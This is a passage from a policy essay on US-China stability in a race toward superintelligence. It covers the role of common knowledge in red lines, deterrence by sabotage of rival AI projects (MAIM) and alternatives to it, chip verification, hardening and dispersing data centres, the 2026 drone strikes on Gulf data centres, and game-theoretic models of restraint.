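*Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) replaces certainty with probability. A fact is common *p*-belief if everyone thinks it at least *p* likely, everyone thinks it at least *p* likely that everyone thinks so, and so on. In the electronic mail game, a government is never more than 50 per cent sure that its last message arrived. The danger therefore never becomes common belief at the two-thirds level that pausing requires, however many messages get through.

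Removing the confirmations solves the problem. Suppose the two governments agree in advance to pause after a single American message. Once the United States sends it, it is 90 per cent sure that China will receive it, which is well above the two-thirds threshold. If China receives the message, it is certain that the United States sent it. Both sides therefore pause nine times in ten. The other time, the message is lost and the United States pauses alone. With confirmations, even 100 messages could not get both sides to pause, because each confirmation gave one side another reply to wait for.

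A third party could also help. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) adds a mediator who informs both players in the same way, so neither depends on the other for news. The players can then coordinate on the risky action if the chance of a lost message is low enough. With the payoffs above, that chance could be almost one in three. An international body that alerted both governments at once could serve as the mediator.

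At a public event, neither side has to worry about whether the last message arrived. If two leaders read the same statement aloud in the same room, each can see that the other has heard it.

Lederman (2017), in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, traces the paradox to a hidden assumption that the players have common knowledge of each other's rationality. If one player thinks the other might well pause even when strict calculation rules it out, both can end up pausing after a few messages. But Morris (2000), in *Faulty Communication*, found that the paradox survives more realistic timing than Rubinstein's and may survive letting the players decide whether to communicate.

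### From the game to two governments

Some of the game's assumptions fit governments well. One side often knows more than the other, and acting alone can hurt the side that does it. Messages also get lost, sometimes after a government has received them but before they reach the people who need them. In January 1995 Russian radar crews detected a Norwegian research rocket and thought it might be an American missile, and Boris Yeltsin's aides activated his nuclear briefcase. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews.

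The automatic confirmation in Rubinstein's game doesn't fit how Beijing handles a crisis. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days or longer. Silence in the game means that a message got lost, but in a real crisis it might mean that officials in Beijing are still meeting. A procedure agreed in advance could distinguish the two cases by having a duty officer acknowledge every alert at once and leave the substantive answer for later. To avoid Rubinstein's trap, neither side should delay its safety measures until that acknowledgement arrives.

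Governments also have satellites, spies and regular meetings, so their beliefs don't depend on a single string of messages. Officials rarely reason through dozens of levels of "they know that we know".

The biggest difference is that both sides in the game have the same interest, since neither gains by continuing while the other pauses. If continuing alone were worth 3 instead of 0, each government would rather continue even if it were certain that the other would pause, and common knowledge would make no difference. Common knowledge can remove doubts about a shared interest, but a state that would exploit its rival's restraint needs another reason to hold back.

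### Whether readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge

Hendrycks and colleagues write that for deterrence to hold, "each side's readiness to maim must be common knowledge", where "maim" means attack a rival's AI project. They want to prevent anyone from misreading such an attack and escalating needlessly.

Deterrence alone doesn't require common knowledge. A driver who believes there is a speed camera will slow down whether or not he thinks the police know he believes it. Similarly, a state that thinks sabotage is likely enough will hold back regardless of what it thinks its rival knows.

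The higher levels matter more to the state making the threat. If Beijing doesn't realise that its threat has worked, it may sabotage a project that Washington was about to stop. The higher levels also matter once an attack has happened. If Beijing launches a cyberattack intended as a limited response, Washington has to recognise it as limited, and Beijing has to expect Washington to do so. Otherwise, Beijing may prepare for massive retaliation and alarm Washington further. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore have a stronger case about preventing escalation than about deterrence, though a high common *p*-belief would probably be enough to prevent escalation too.

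They claim that MAIM is already the default and needs no lengthy treaty negotiations, only that states "collectively recognize their strategic situation". That requirement also weakens the claim. Two countries can be vulnerable to sabotage without realising it, and the vulnerability deters neither until they do, so at most the vulnerability is the default. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that states do recognize their situation, and add that low trust between the United States and China makes it harder to reach common knowledge by talking.

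Common knowledge that a rival has crossed the line is harder to reach if the line is a matter of degree. Suppose the limit is 50 per cent automated research, a laboratory has reached 60 per cent, and the two governments' estimates can differ by one point. If Washington's estimate is 60, Beijing's may be 59. If Beijing's is 59, Beijing cannot rule out that Washington's is 58. Ten such steps lead to an estimate of 50, which is within the limit. So although both governments know that the laboratory has crossed the line, this is not common knowledge.

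Lederman made the same argument in 2018 about two people looking at the mast of a toy sailboat, and concluded that people never have common knowledge of anything. The philosopher Daniel Immerman replied that the argument fails if both people know that the values in between don't occur. A line of kind has this sort of gap, since a government either has expelled the inspectors from a data centre or hasn't. Few officials would follow ten steps of such reasoning anyway, but if Washington's estimate were 51 per cent, a single step would create doubt.

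### What secrecy costs

A secret capability can't deter anyone. In the mid-1980s the Soviet Union put into service a system called Perimeter, which could order nuclear retaliation even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. Perimeter may have reassured Soviet commanders, but because Moscow kept it secret from Washington, it gave the United States no extra reason to hold back.

Revealing a capability can destroy it, however. Suppose China had a 60 per cent chance of sabotaging an American project, but American officials put the chance at only 20 per cent. China would want to correct them, but if it proved that it had access to the laboratory's network, the laboratory might close the hole and reduce the real chance to 20 per cent. China would then have gained nothing, because the officials' original estimate would be right.

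In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), the political scientists Brendan Green and Austin Long argue that states are more willing to reveal a secret capability when they have substitutes for it and the rival would struggle to counter it. Missile submarines are hard to counter even though everyone knows they are at sea, because their locations stay secret. A foothold in a laboratory's network is probably easy to counter once revealed, because engineers who learn that there is an intruder can search every machine. A state with dozens of footholds might still be willing to reveal one, since it could use the others as substitutes.

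Governments sometimes prefer to avoid common knowledge. Israel has never officially admitted that it has nuclear weapons, although other governments have long believed it does. In 1969 Richard Nixon and Golda Meir reached an understanding that Israel would neither test nor declare its weapons, and the United States stopped pressing it about them. Arab governments would have learned little from an open declaration, but they would have come under more pressure to respond. A government that discovers covert sabotage may likewise keep quiet to avoid having to retaliate.

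Hendrycks and colleagues recommend both common knowledge and cyberattacks that "leave few overt signs of intrusion". States could combine the two by announcing a general policy of sabotage and hiding each operation. The announcement might deter a rival, but it wouldn't help the rival interpret an attack it had mistaken for a hardware fault.

### When the same words mean different things

Lewis's account depends on people drawing the same conclusion from the same public event. If two governments hear the same statement but understand it differently, each will be wrong about what the other has accepted. That can be worse than no statement, because both think the matter is settled.

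The United States and China have different names for the dialogue they agreed to hold in September 2026. Axios reported that Washington called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026) reported that a Chinese statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference is less dangerous than it sounds because it is public, so each side knows that the other hasn't adopted its term. If Beijing had copied the American name, the disagreement would have been harder to notice.

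If the American and Chinese governments promised to tell each other before training a "super intelligence", they could disagree about what they had promised. American officials might use the term for AI in general and expect to hear about every major new model, while Chinese officials might take it to mean AI far beyond human abilities and expect to report nothing for years. If China then released a powerful model without notice, American officials would think it had broken its promise, while Chinese officials would consider the release routine. "Meaningful human control" carries a similar risk, and the disagreement would be harder to notice because both governments could readily endorse the phrase.

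Translation adds to the problem. The Chinese word usually translated as "deterrence", *weishe*, also covers compellence, or forcing a rival to do something. An American who calls a policy only deterrence may therefore sound more threatening in Chinese than intended.

### What glossaries, exercises and meetings can add

Shared glossaries have a mixed record in nuclear arms control. American and Chinese scientists published a bilingual glossary of about 1,000 terms in 2008. The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 2015 with a list of more than 200, after several years of work led by China. Most of the terms on the five-power list were technical, and agreeing on them didn't settle what each government would do with its weapons. In a similar glossary for AI, governments could define "training run" fairly easily. To define "super intelligence", they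 would have to decide whether today's models count, and a government that benefits from the ambiguity might not want to resolve it.

Joint exercises can test whether the two sides agree in practice. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and the United States later accused the Soviet Union of probable violations. The accusation depended partly on geology. Shock waves travel better through the rock under the Soviet test site than through the rock in Nevada, so a Soviet test looks bigger on a distant seismograph than a Nevada test of the same size. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site. The two governments agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the 1974 treaty came into force that December. The experiment helped by giving both sides the same measurements to argue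 from, but better relations between Reagan and Gorbachev had made it possible and deserve some of the credit.

American and Chinese engineers could try something similar by separately estimating how much of the same sample of research the AI had led. If one team estimated 26 per cent and the other 60, the governments would learn that their red line was ambiguous before they had to enforce it.

Unofficial dialogues are useful for discussing ideas that officials aren't ready to accept. In June 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that missile defences would drive the arms race. Kosygin was indignant, because he thought defence was moral and attack was not. Scientists from both countries had been debating missile defences at the Pugwash conferences and in a smaller Soviet-American study group. In 1972 the two governments signed a treaty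 limiting these defences. Historians disagree about how much the scientists contributed to it, since both sides also wanted to save money.

A co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, replying to Wildeford and Delaney, recommends both official and unofficial talks to clarify red lines. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue has brought American and Chinese experts together since 2019, and Reuters says its work informs official discussions. But even if the experts reach common knowledge, their governments may not. An American official who reads the experts' proposals can't tell whether anyone in the Chinese leadership has read them, let alone agreed with them. The governments have to adopt the ideas publicly to establish common knowledge between them.

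Summits are the most visible way to create common knowledge. In Geneva in November 1985, Reagan and Gorbachev declared in a joint statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The statement was public, and each government knew what the other had endorsed. The understanding that Trump and Xi reportedly reached in Shenzhen on military AI has no published text, so neither government can be as sure of what the other thinks it accepted. But even a clear public statement can't guarantee restraint. The leaders of the five nuclear-weapon states repeated the 1985 sentence in January 2022. The next month, Russia invaded Ukraine and Vladimir Putin put his nuclear forces on special alert.

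## Specialised, exposed and hardened AI infrastructure

Rivals study a state's data centres and chips for evidence of what it intends, because a data centre takes years to build or move, while a leader can withdraw a promise in an afternoon. The layout of the data centres also affects whether an early attack looks worthwhile.

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account of this problem in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make another state less safe. Jervis argued that it is worst when attacking is easier than defending and outsiders can't tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. When they can tell the difference, a peaceful state can arm without alarming anyone, an aggressor gives itself away early, and two states can agree to ban offensive weapons.

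In AI, the offensive posture would be a bid for a decisive advantage, and the harmless one would be ordinary commercial AI. Jervis's two conditions then give four situations:

| | Attacking an AI project is easy | Attacking an AI project is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can't tell a bid for dominance from ordinary business | Any large project may alarm a rival that is able to strike it | A worried rival races, because it can't strike |
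| Outsiders can tell them apart | A bid for dominance invites a strike, but ordinary business is fairly safe | The rival gets a warning but can do little about it |

Jervis considered the last combination the safest, because an aggressor who can't conquer anything does little harm. That reasoning doesn't carry over to AI, because a fortified data centre, unlike a fort, protects a project that may itself be the threat. Most of the dispute over AI infrastructure comes from this difference. Making projects easier to tell apart is less controversial than making them harder to attack.

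### Separating training from services

Wildeford and Delaney mention more specialised infrastructure as one way for states to support MAIM. Each country would train frontier models only at declared sites and serve its customers from other sites. Inspectors at a customer site would only have to establish whether anyone was training a large model there, not how advanced it was. A state could also slow a rival's research without cutting off the software that a hospital uses.

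The obvious obstacle is that the same chips can both serve customers and train models, and companies save money by switching them between the two. Suppose a company needs 100,000 chips to serve its customers at the busiest hour but only 60,000 on average. If it can switch chips between jobs, it has an average of 40,000 to spare for training. Under a rule that kept the jobs apart, the company would have to buy another 40,000 chips to do the same training.

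Training and inference also overlap. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and the developer updates it according to how well it did. The attempts are inference, like answering customers, and can take up much of the computing. A company could run them at the sites that serve its customers and send the results to a much smaller training site. The automated research that a recursion line would limit is also inference, so it could run entirely at the sites that serve customers.

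Owners might not want the separation either. An attack on a site that only trains models would harm few bystanders, which would make the attack easier to justify. Supporters of MAIM see that as an advantage, but a company that feared an attack would have a reason to train models and serve customers from the same building.

### Hardware that proves what a chip is doing

Separate sites would be easier to trust if the chips themselves could prove how their owner was using them. Researchers have suggested several ways to do this:

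| Proposal | How it would work | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | A secret key inside the chip signs a statement of what software the chip is running | Nvidia has sold a version since its H100 chip, mainly to protect customers' data |
| Training records | Chips save occasional snapshots of a model, and inspectors repeat parts of the training to check the developer's account | Researchers have tested parts of the method on small models |
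| Fixed connections | A chip exchanges data at full speed only with a small group of others | Design studies |
| Expiring licences | A chip stops unless it regularly receives a new signed permission | Design studies |
| Guarantee processor | A second processor, sealed in with the chip, enforces rules that governments have agreed | Early research |

Yonadav Shavit proposed the training records in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Kulp and colleagues at RAND examined fixed connections and expiring licences in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), and Petrie and colleagues described the guarantee processor in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). Fixed connections would suit specialised infrastructure particularly well, because frontier training needs thousands of chips that exchange data very quickly, while serving customers takes far fewer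 at a time. A site that only serves customers could therefore use chips that physically can't join a large training run.

All five face the difficulty that the owner has the chip and can take it apart. In October 2025 academic researchers used cheap equipment to extract attestation keys from Intel and AMD server processors, and showed that this could undermine Nvidia's attestation too. A government has far more resources. A tamper-evident seal would help only if inspectors came back to check it.

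Each government also has to trust hardware that its rival may have designed. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors or kill switches. A chip that reported on its owner to Washington would confirm Beijing's suspicions. The two countries could design the hardware together, but that would take years, and the millions of chips already in use would lack it. As of late 2026, attestation is a commercial product, but the United States and China have no hardware that both accept as proof of what a chip has done.

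### The case for staying exposed

A state gains little from distinguishing dangerous AI projects from others if it cannot act against the dangerous ones. Supporters of MAIM therefore want AI projects to remain open to attack, and they suggest several measures to make that exposure less dangerous.

Governments could put large data centres in remote places. Delaney lists this among policies for people who prefer MAIM to an American AI race, and adds that the sites should be separate from critical military and civilian infrastructure. An attack would then kill fewer people and be less likely to look like the start of a wider war.

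States could also agree not to fortify. A comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay defends MAIM and suggests that states which value mutual vulnerability might keep their computing power centralised even after technology lets them spread it out. That is a lot to ask of a company, which would have to give up protection against fires, storms and power cuts as well as against attack by China.

A joint off-switch would go further by requiring both governments to sign the expiring licences for chips at frontier training sites. Either could then stop the other's training by refusing to sign. Nobody would die, and the chips would work again once the two governments settled their dispute. If each licence lasted 30 days, training would stop at most 30 days after a refusal. With a breakout time of six weeks, a government would have 12 days to notice that a red line had been crossed and decide whether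 to refuse. But either government could also use the switch for blackmail in a dispute over trade or Taiwan. Specialised infrastructure would limit the damage, because a refusal would leave customers' services running.

### The ABM Treaty and its end

The closest precedent for an agreement to stay exposed is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in May 1972. Both governments agreed to leave almost all of their cities undefended. Each country could defend two areas, with up to 100 interceptor missiles at each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one area.

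The reasoning was that missile defences could make a first strike more tempting. A country that attacked first would destroy many of its enemy's missiles on the ground, and its defences might then stop the few that survived. Even a peaceful country's defences would push the other side to build more missiles to overwhelm them. Without defences, neither side could expect to escape retaliation.

Satellites could monitor the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty because missile defence needs huge radars that take years to build. In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of building an illegal one near Krasnoyarsk, and in 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the violation. A large excavation for an underground data centre would probably also be visible to satellites.

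The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted 30 years and ended mainly because of countries that were not party to it. In December 2001 George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice, arguing that the treaty stopped the United States from defending itself against terrorists and "rogue states". The treaty ended in June 2002, and the next day Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, an agreement to cut nuclear warheads. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented several new nuclear weapons, designed to get past missile defences, as Russia's answer. The end of the treaty did not lead to war, but it fed the kind of arms competition the treaty was meant to prevent.

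A pact not to fortify AI projects could fail for the same reason. A data centre left vulnerable to attack by China is also vulnerable to Iran, North Korea and terrorists, and a government can't easily tell its citizens that it left the building unprotected to reassure Beijing.

A more basic weakness of the analogy is that the ABM Treaty preserved each side's ability to retaliate, while an agreement to keep AI projects exposed would preserve each side's ability to attack first.

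### Mazarr's "Resilient Equilibrium"

Mazarr starts from that weakness. His alternative, "Resilient Equilibrium", has four elements:

- Restraint, beginning with the mutual pledge not to attack AI projects. Mazarr would add openness about the American posture, cooperation against shared dangers such as terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons, and visible restraint in using new AI capabilities.
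- Intelligence, both on China's progress and on accidents or misuse anywhere.
- Continued investment in AI, so that the United States never falls far enough behind to feel desperate.
- Resilience, which he considers the most important. It includes hiding, dispersing, hardening and duplicating AI infrastructure, and also protecting society more generally, through better cybersecurity, disaster recovery and practice at working through disruption.

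Assured retaliation backs all four. The United States would keep a wide range of ways to hit back, so that no attacker could expect to get away with a strike. Mazarr accepts that promises alone won't be enough, because the two countries trust each other too little.

The plan's second and fourth elements are in tension, because Mazarr wants the United States to know as much as possible about Chinese AI while hiding parts of its own. If China did the same, each side would know less and fear a surprise more. His answer depends on his expectation that progress will be gradual, so that a state could miss a few steps without disaster. He acknowledges that a single profound threshold could change this, and a fast intelligence recursion might be such a threshold.

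Hendrycks and Khoja, by contrast, think a state that hardens its projects and refuses inspections after repeated warnings has confirmed that its intentions are belligerent. But the state may have hardened its projects because it believed the threat of sabotage. If a saboteur treats hardening as proof of aggression, its own warnings could prompt the hardening that it then uses to justify an attack.

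### Whether a data centre is more like a city or a missile

Both camps cite the Cold War as evidence, and each is partly right. Under mutual assured destruction, the superpowers left their cities exposed, through the ABM Treaty, and protected their missiles in concrete silos and in submarines that the enemy couldn't find. Strategists feared exposed missiles, because a government that expects to lose its missiles in a first strike may fire them early.

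MAIM treats frontier data centres like cities, as valuable assets whose exposure makes both sides careful because neither wants to lose its own. Mazarr treats them more like missiles, because if the United States depended on AI for its defence and China could destroy that AI within hours, each would have a reason to act first in a crisis.

A frontier data centre can be both, and the balance may shift. While AI mostly writes software and answers customers, losing it would be expensive but wouldn't leave a country defenceless. Once AI runs cyber defences or helps to plan military operations, exposure becomes much more dangerous. The same agreement could therefore reassure both sides at first and frighten them years later. Keeping military AI in separate, protected buildings would help, though the rival would want to be sure that nobody was training a superintelligence inside them.

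### A small game

A simple game shows what each reading implies. Suppose that the United States and China each choose whether to harden their AI projects or leave them exposed. The first number in each cell is what the outcome is worth to the United States, and the second is what it is worth to China. The values are invented to fit the case for MAIM:

| | China stays exposed | China hardens |
|---|---|---|
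| The United States stays exposed | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| The United States hardens | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here mutual exposure is good for both states, because neither can race for dominance. A state that hardens alone does better still, because it can race while protected. The United States is better off hardening whatever China does: it gets 4 instead of 3 if China stays exposed, and 1 instead of 0 if China hardens. The same is true of China. Both therefore harden, and each gets 1 instead of the 3 it would have had if both had stayed exposed.

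Mazarr's view can be modelled by swapping the values of mutual exposure and mutual hardening, so that two exposed states get 1 each and two hardened states get 3 each. Hardening is still the better choice whatever the other side does, but now it leads to the best joint outcome. Both readings therefore predict that both sides will harden without an agreement, but the camps disagree about whether that would be a failure.

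In the MAIM version, a pact not to fortify could hold, but only if construction is slow and easy to see. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that China notices American bunkers going up and stops the project before they are finished, which leaves the United States with nothing. Hardening alone is then worth 2 on average, less than the 3 from mutual exposure. If a state doesn't attack while it is hardening its own sites, each side does better to stay exposed as long as it is more than 50 per cent sure that the other will.

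### How concentrated frontier computing is

Sabotage is most effective against a rival that depends on a few large sites, as the frontier projects do at present. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026) ranks xAI's Colossus 2 first among operating sites, at about 946 megawatts. At 10,000 H100 chips per 10 megawatts, that is enough power for roughly 950,000 chips, or nearly 5 per cent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch's count. This is only a rough guide, because newer chips do more work with the same power. Losing the whole site could interrupt xAI's frontier work, but about 95 per cent of the world's chips would still be running.

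The United States and China are unequally exposed to attacks on data centres. A 2025 Epoch survey of AI supercomputers found about 75 per cent of the computing power in the United States and 15 per cent in China, though it covered only a minority of the world's machines. China has less to lose from an exchange of attacks, but it may find it harder to make up for the loss of one large site.

### The cost of going underground

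Participants in this debate sometimes estimate that an underground data centre takes three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one. The estimate has little evidence behind it, because nobody is known to have finished a frontier-scale data centre underground. Existing underground data centres are much smaller, and many occupy existing mines or bunkers. Hendrycks and Khoja consider data centres too large and hot to bury easily, but do not estimate how much longer burying one would take.

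Heat is an obstacle to putting a data centre underground. Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses becomes heat, so a gigawatt site has to get rid of about a gigawatt of it, even if the chips are buried. Some of the cooling and power equipment has to stay at the surface, where outsiders can see it, so a bunker would protect the chips, the most expensive part of the site, without hiding the site.

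If the estimate is roughly right, hardening would set a country back by years in a race. Epoch reported in late 2025 that companies can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in two years or less. Taking two years as the baseline, a hardened one would take three to five times as long, or six to ten years, and by then the chips planned for it would be obsolete. A country with a six-month lead could lose it long before construction finished. This favours MAIM as long as the race is close and short. Over a decade or more, the delay matters less, and a government that started early could have its bunkers ready.

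### Training across distant sites

Spreading a project over several sites might protect it sooner. Until recently, developers had to keep their chips close together, because chips in a training run exchange data after almost every step. DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, reduces that need. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps, and then the groups combine their changes to the model. In the original experiments, eight groups trained a small language model about as well as the usual method did, while exchanging 500 times less data.

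Some companies are using this greater freedom to link a few huge sites with their own fibre-optic cables, as Microsoft did in 2025 with data centres in Wisconsin and Georgia. Others train models on scattered machines connected by the ordinary internet. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model on machines across three continents.

A network of a few giant sites could survive the loss of one, but satellites can see all of them. Scattered small sites would be hard to find, but they are still far from being able to handle frontier training. Epoch estimated in late 2025 that the largest training runs spread across such sites used about 1,000 times less computing than the largest conventional runs. It also found that they were growing about 20-fold each year, compared with about fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink fourfold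 each year and close in about five years. Few trends like this last so long, but a treaty that relied on frontier training staying in one place might stop working before the end of the decade.

Dispersal protects a project less when each site is easy to disable. Suppose that a project is spread over ten sites and can continue with any three. If an attacker has an 80 per cent chance of disabling each site, and the outcomes are independent, it stops the project about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent if the project had a single site. If better protection cuts the chance per site to 50 per cent, the attacker stops the dispersed project only about 5 per cent of the time. Dispersal and hardening therefore work much better together. The outcomes may not be independent, however, because a flaw in software that all ten sites share could let an attacker disable them together.

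### Strong security and what a rival can see

Hardening includes protecting a model's weights from theft as well as physically securing the site. The weights are the numbers that training produces. They fit on a few hard drives, and anyone who copies them has the model. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at RAND defined five levels of protection, the fifth of which is meant to withstand the most determined operations of the most capable states.

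Delaney suggests that people who prefer MAIM should not aim for the fifth level. A rival that can see into a project is less likely to panic, and one that can disrupt it by cyberattack has less need for missiles. A lagging state may also have less reason to strike if it expects to keep up by stealing the leader's model, and strong security removes that expectation. Delaney lists it among the reasons China might never attack.

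However, a laboratory can't leave a weakness that only Chinese intelligence could exploit. Criminals and smaller states could use it too, and a stolen model that can help design weapons would endanger China as well as the United States. Delaney also suggests that China could plant hidden flaws in an American model, or just claim that it had, so that the United States no longer trusted its own AI. The United States would need good security to find out whether the claim was true.

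A laboratory could guard its model weights at the highest level and still let inspectors count its chips, watch its power use and question the people who approve its research. A rival would then depend on what the host chose to show instead of what its own spies saw, and would lose its independent check on the host's honesty. It would therefore need good inspections in place before the laboratory shut the spies out. If security improved first, the rival would for a time see almost nothing of the project and could stop it only with missiles.

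### The strikes on data centres in the Gulf

Until 2026, the argument about attacks on data centres was almost entirely hypothetical. On 28 February that year, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In early March, drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and another landed close enough to damage one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud division confirmed all three incidents, according to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026). Water used to fight the fires added to the damage.

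A second Bahrain site was damaged in April. In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed another, much larger strike, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles* (2026), but this strike has not been confirmed.

The disruption from the strikes seemed mild at first but lasted much longer than expected. WTOP News' *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) described it as localised and limited. Amazon groups its data centres so that others can take over if one fails, but it had lost two of its three groups in the UAE. Its guards and fences, meant to keep out intruders, could not stop drones. In March the company estimated that restoring power and connections would take at least a day. More than six months later, Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data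 centres* (2026) reported that Amazon could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the UAE. The company had also given up on recovering data in Bahrain that customers hadn't moved before the failure. By then most of its UAE customers were running again from other regions.

Both sides of the debate can cite these results. Relatively cheap weapons put large commercial buildings out of action for over half a year, which supports Hendrycks and Khoja's view that data centres are easy to disable. But the services mostly survived because Amazon had capacity elsewhere, which supports Mazarr's case for dispersal. No other site could have taken over a frontier training run that filled one giant campus.

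Iran struck Gulf data centres as part of a war already under way, not to slow anyone's progress towards superintelligence, and it hit cloud services rather than a frontier laboratory. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that the United States had made the sites targets by also using them for military purposes. Iran's Mehr news agency likewise holds that a data centre serving both the economy and the military loses the immunity of a civilian building. Mehr's argument is self-serving, but it matters for specialised infrastructure. A company that mixes civilian customers and military work in one building may hope that the customers will protect it, but an enemy may treat the whole building as a military target.

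The taboo against attacking data centres is also weaker than it was when Wildeford and Delaney relied on it in 2025. Mehr cites satellite images, published in October 2026 by the analyst Brady Africk, of damaged roofs at two Russian data centres linked to the technology company Yandex. Such attacks now have precedents in two wars, but none in peacetime or between two nuclear-armed states. A strike under MAIM would be a peacetime attack by one nuclear-armed state on another.

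EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reported in late October that work on more than $100 billion of large AI projects in the Gulf had generally continued despite occasional fighting and much more expensive insurance, though some boards had become more cautious about new commitments. Protection ranges from nets and jamming equipment to missile defences and underground halls. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told EnterpriseAM that the cost of this protection makes the economics of building there look much less certain.

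The UAE's largest AI project was to be a single 5-gigawatt campus covering 26 square kilometres in Abu Dhabi. Six people familiar with the plans told Reuters that the government was revising them after Iranian attacks (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). The campus will probably become a network of sites across the country, with air defences, blast-resistant concrete and some buildings underground. Officials were considering putting the most sensitive data, including the military's, inside mountains. G42, the Emirati company in charge, said only that work was progressing as planned and that it kept the details under review.

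The first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, is staying where it is. Its location near an air base that hosts American troops was not public until April, when Iran's armed forces released a video with a map and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people confirmed the location to Reuters. If Iran can find a site that large, the United States and China can presumably find each other's, so hiding is probably the least practical part of Mazarr's plan for the largest data centres. The site is also close to a military target, which Delaney's advice on remote siting is meant to avoid.

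The UAE is choosing to disperse its AI infrastructure and protect it with concrete because of Iran, not to deter a bid for superintelligence. American companies may do the same at home if they come to fear drones. Nets and jammers would stop a small drone but not a major power's missiles, so an agreement between the United States and China could allow them and still ban deep bunkers. Such a rule would at least distinguish between types of protection rather than degrees of it, and satellites could check compliance while a bunker was being dug.

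## Keeping a line over time, by habit or by treaty

No court can make a great power keep its word about AI, and the United States and China can each veto any order from the UN Security Council. A red line between them lasts only while each expects to do better by respecting it than by crossing it. That expectation depends on how soon the other side would discover a crossing and how much the side that crossed would then lose.

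Enemies can keep a line by habit even in war. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the political scientist Robert Axelrod described British and German troops who faced each other from the same trenches for weeks. They often stopped shooting at mealtimes, without negotiating and against orders, because a unit that broke the habit could expect to be shelled during its own dinner the next day. Generals ended many of these truces by ordering raids, which the soldiers couldn't fake.

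### When restraint pays

Game theorists model keeping a line as a repeated game. Suppose two states decide in each round whether to respect a line. A state gets *R* in a round when both respect it, *T* when it cheats and the other doesn't, and *P* when neither respects it. If the victim takes *k* rounds to respond and then stops respecting the line for good, the cheater gains *T* − *R* in each of the first *k* rounds and loses *R* − *P* in every round after that.

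Let *d* be the weight a state puts on the next round compared with the present one. If *d* is 0.8, a payoff next round counts for 80 per cent as much as the same payoff now. Impatience lowers *d*, and so does any chance that there will be no next round. The first *k* rounds then carry a share 1 − *d*ᵏ of the total weight, and all the later rounds together carry *d*ᵏ. Restraint pays if the later losses outweigh the early gains:

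*d*ᵏ(*R* − *P*) ≥ (1 − *d*ᵏ)(*T* − *R*), or *d*ᵏ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. If the victim responds after one round, *d* must be at least 0.5. The minimum rises to about 0.79 if the response takes three rounds, and to about 0.94 if it takes twelve. With good monitoring, even a short-sighted government will therefore keep to the line, because its rival will catch a violation quickly.

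The rule of abandoning restraint for good after one breach works badly when monitors make mistakes. If each round carried a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, restraint between two honest states would last only 20 rounds on average. A milder punishment would let them recover from mistakes, but it would also deter cheating less.

### When one cheat can end the game

The condition assumes that the victim can eventually respond. A state that gained a decisive advantage by cheating would never reach the rounds in which it gets *P*. It would keep getting at least *T*, which is more than *R*, so no value of *d* would be high enough to deter cheating. This is the main reason to doubt that habits of restraint from other fields will carry over to superintelligence.

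Even a small chance of a decisive advantage can make cheating worthwhile. Suppose the victim responds after one round, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the cheating state has a decisive advantage by then, worth 20 units in each later round. Its average payoff in later rounds rises from 1 to 2.9, and the required *d* rises from 0.5 to about 0.95. At 11 per cent the average is above 3, so cheating beats restraint even for a state that cares about the future as much as the present.

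Restraint can also break down before anyone can win. If both states know that a secret project will become decisive in five years, each expects the other to cheat then. Neither has much to lose by cheating in the fourth year, since restraint is about to end anyway, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to the present. Restraint is easier to keep in practice because real governments don't know the date. Fear of losing control also helps, because a state that thinks its own superintelligence is as likely to destroy it as to serve it has much less to gain by cheating.

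### Incidents at sea

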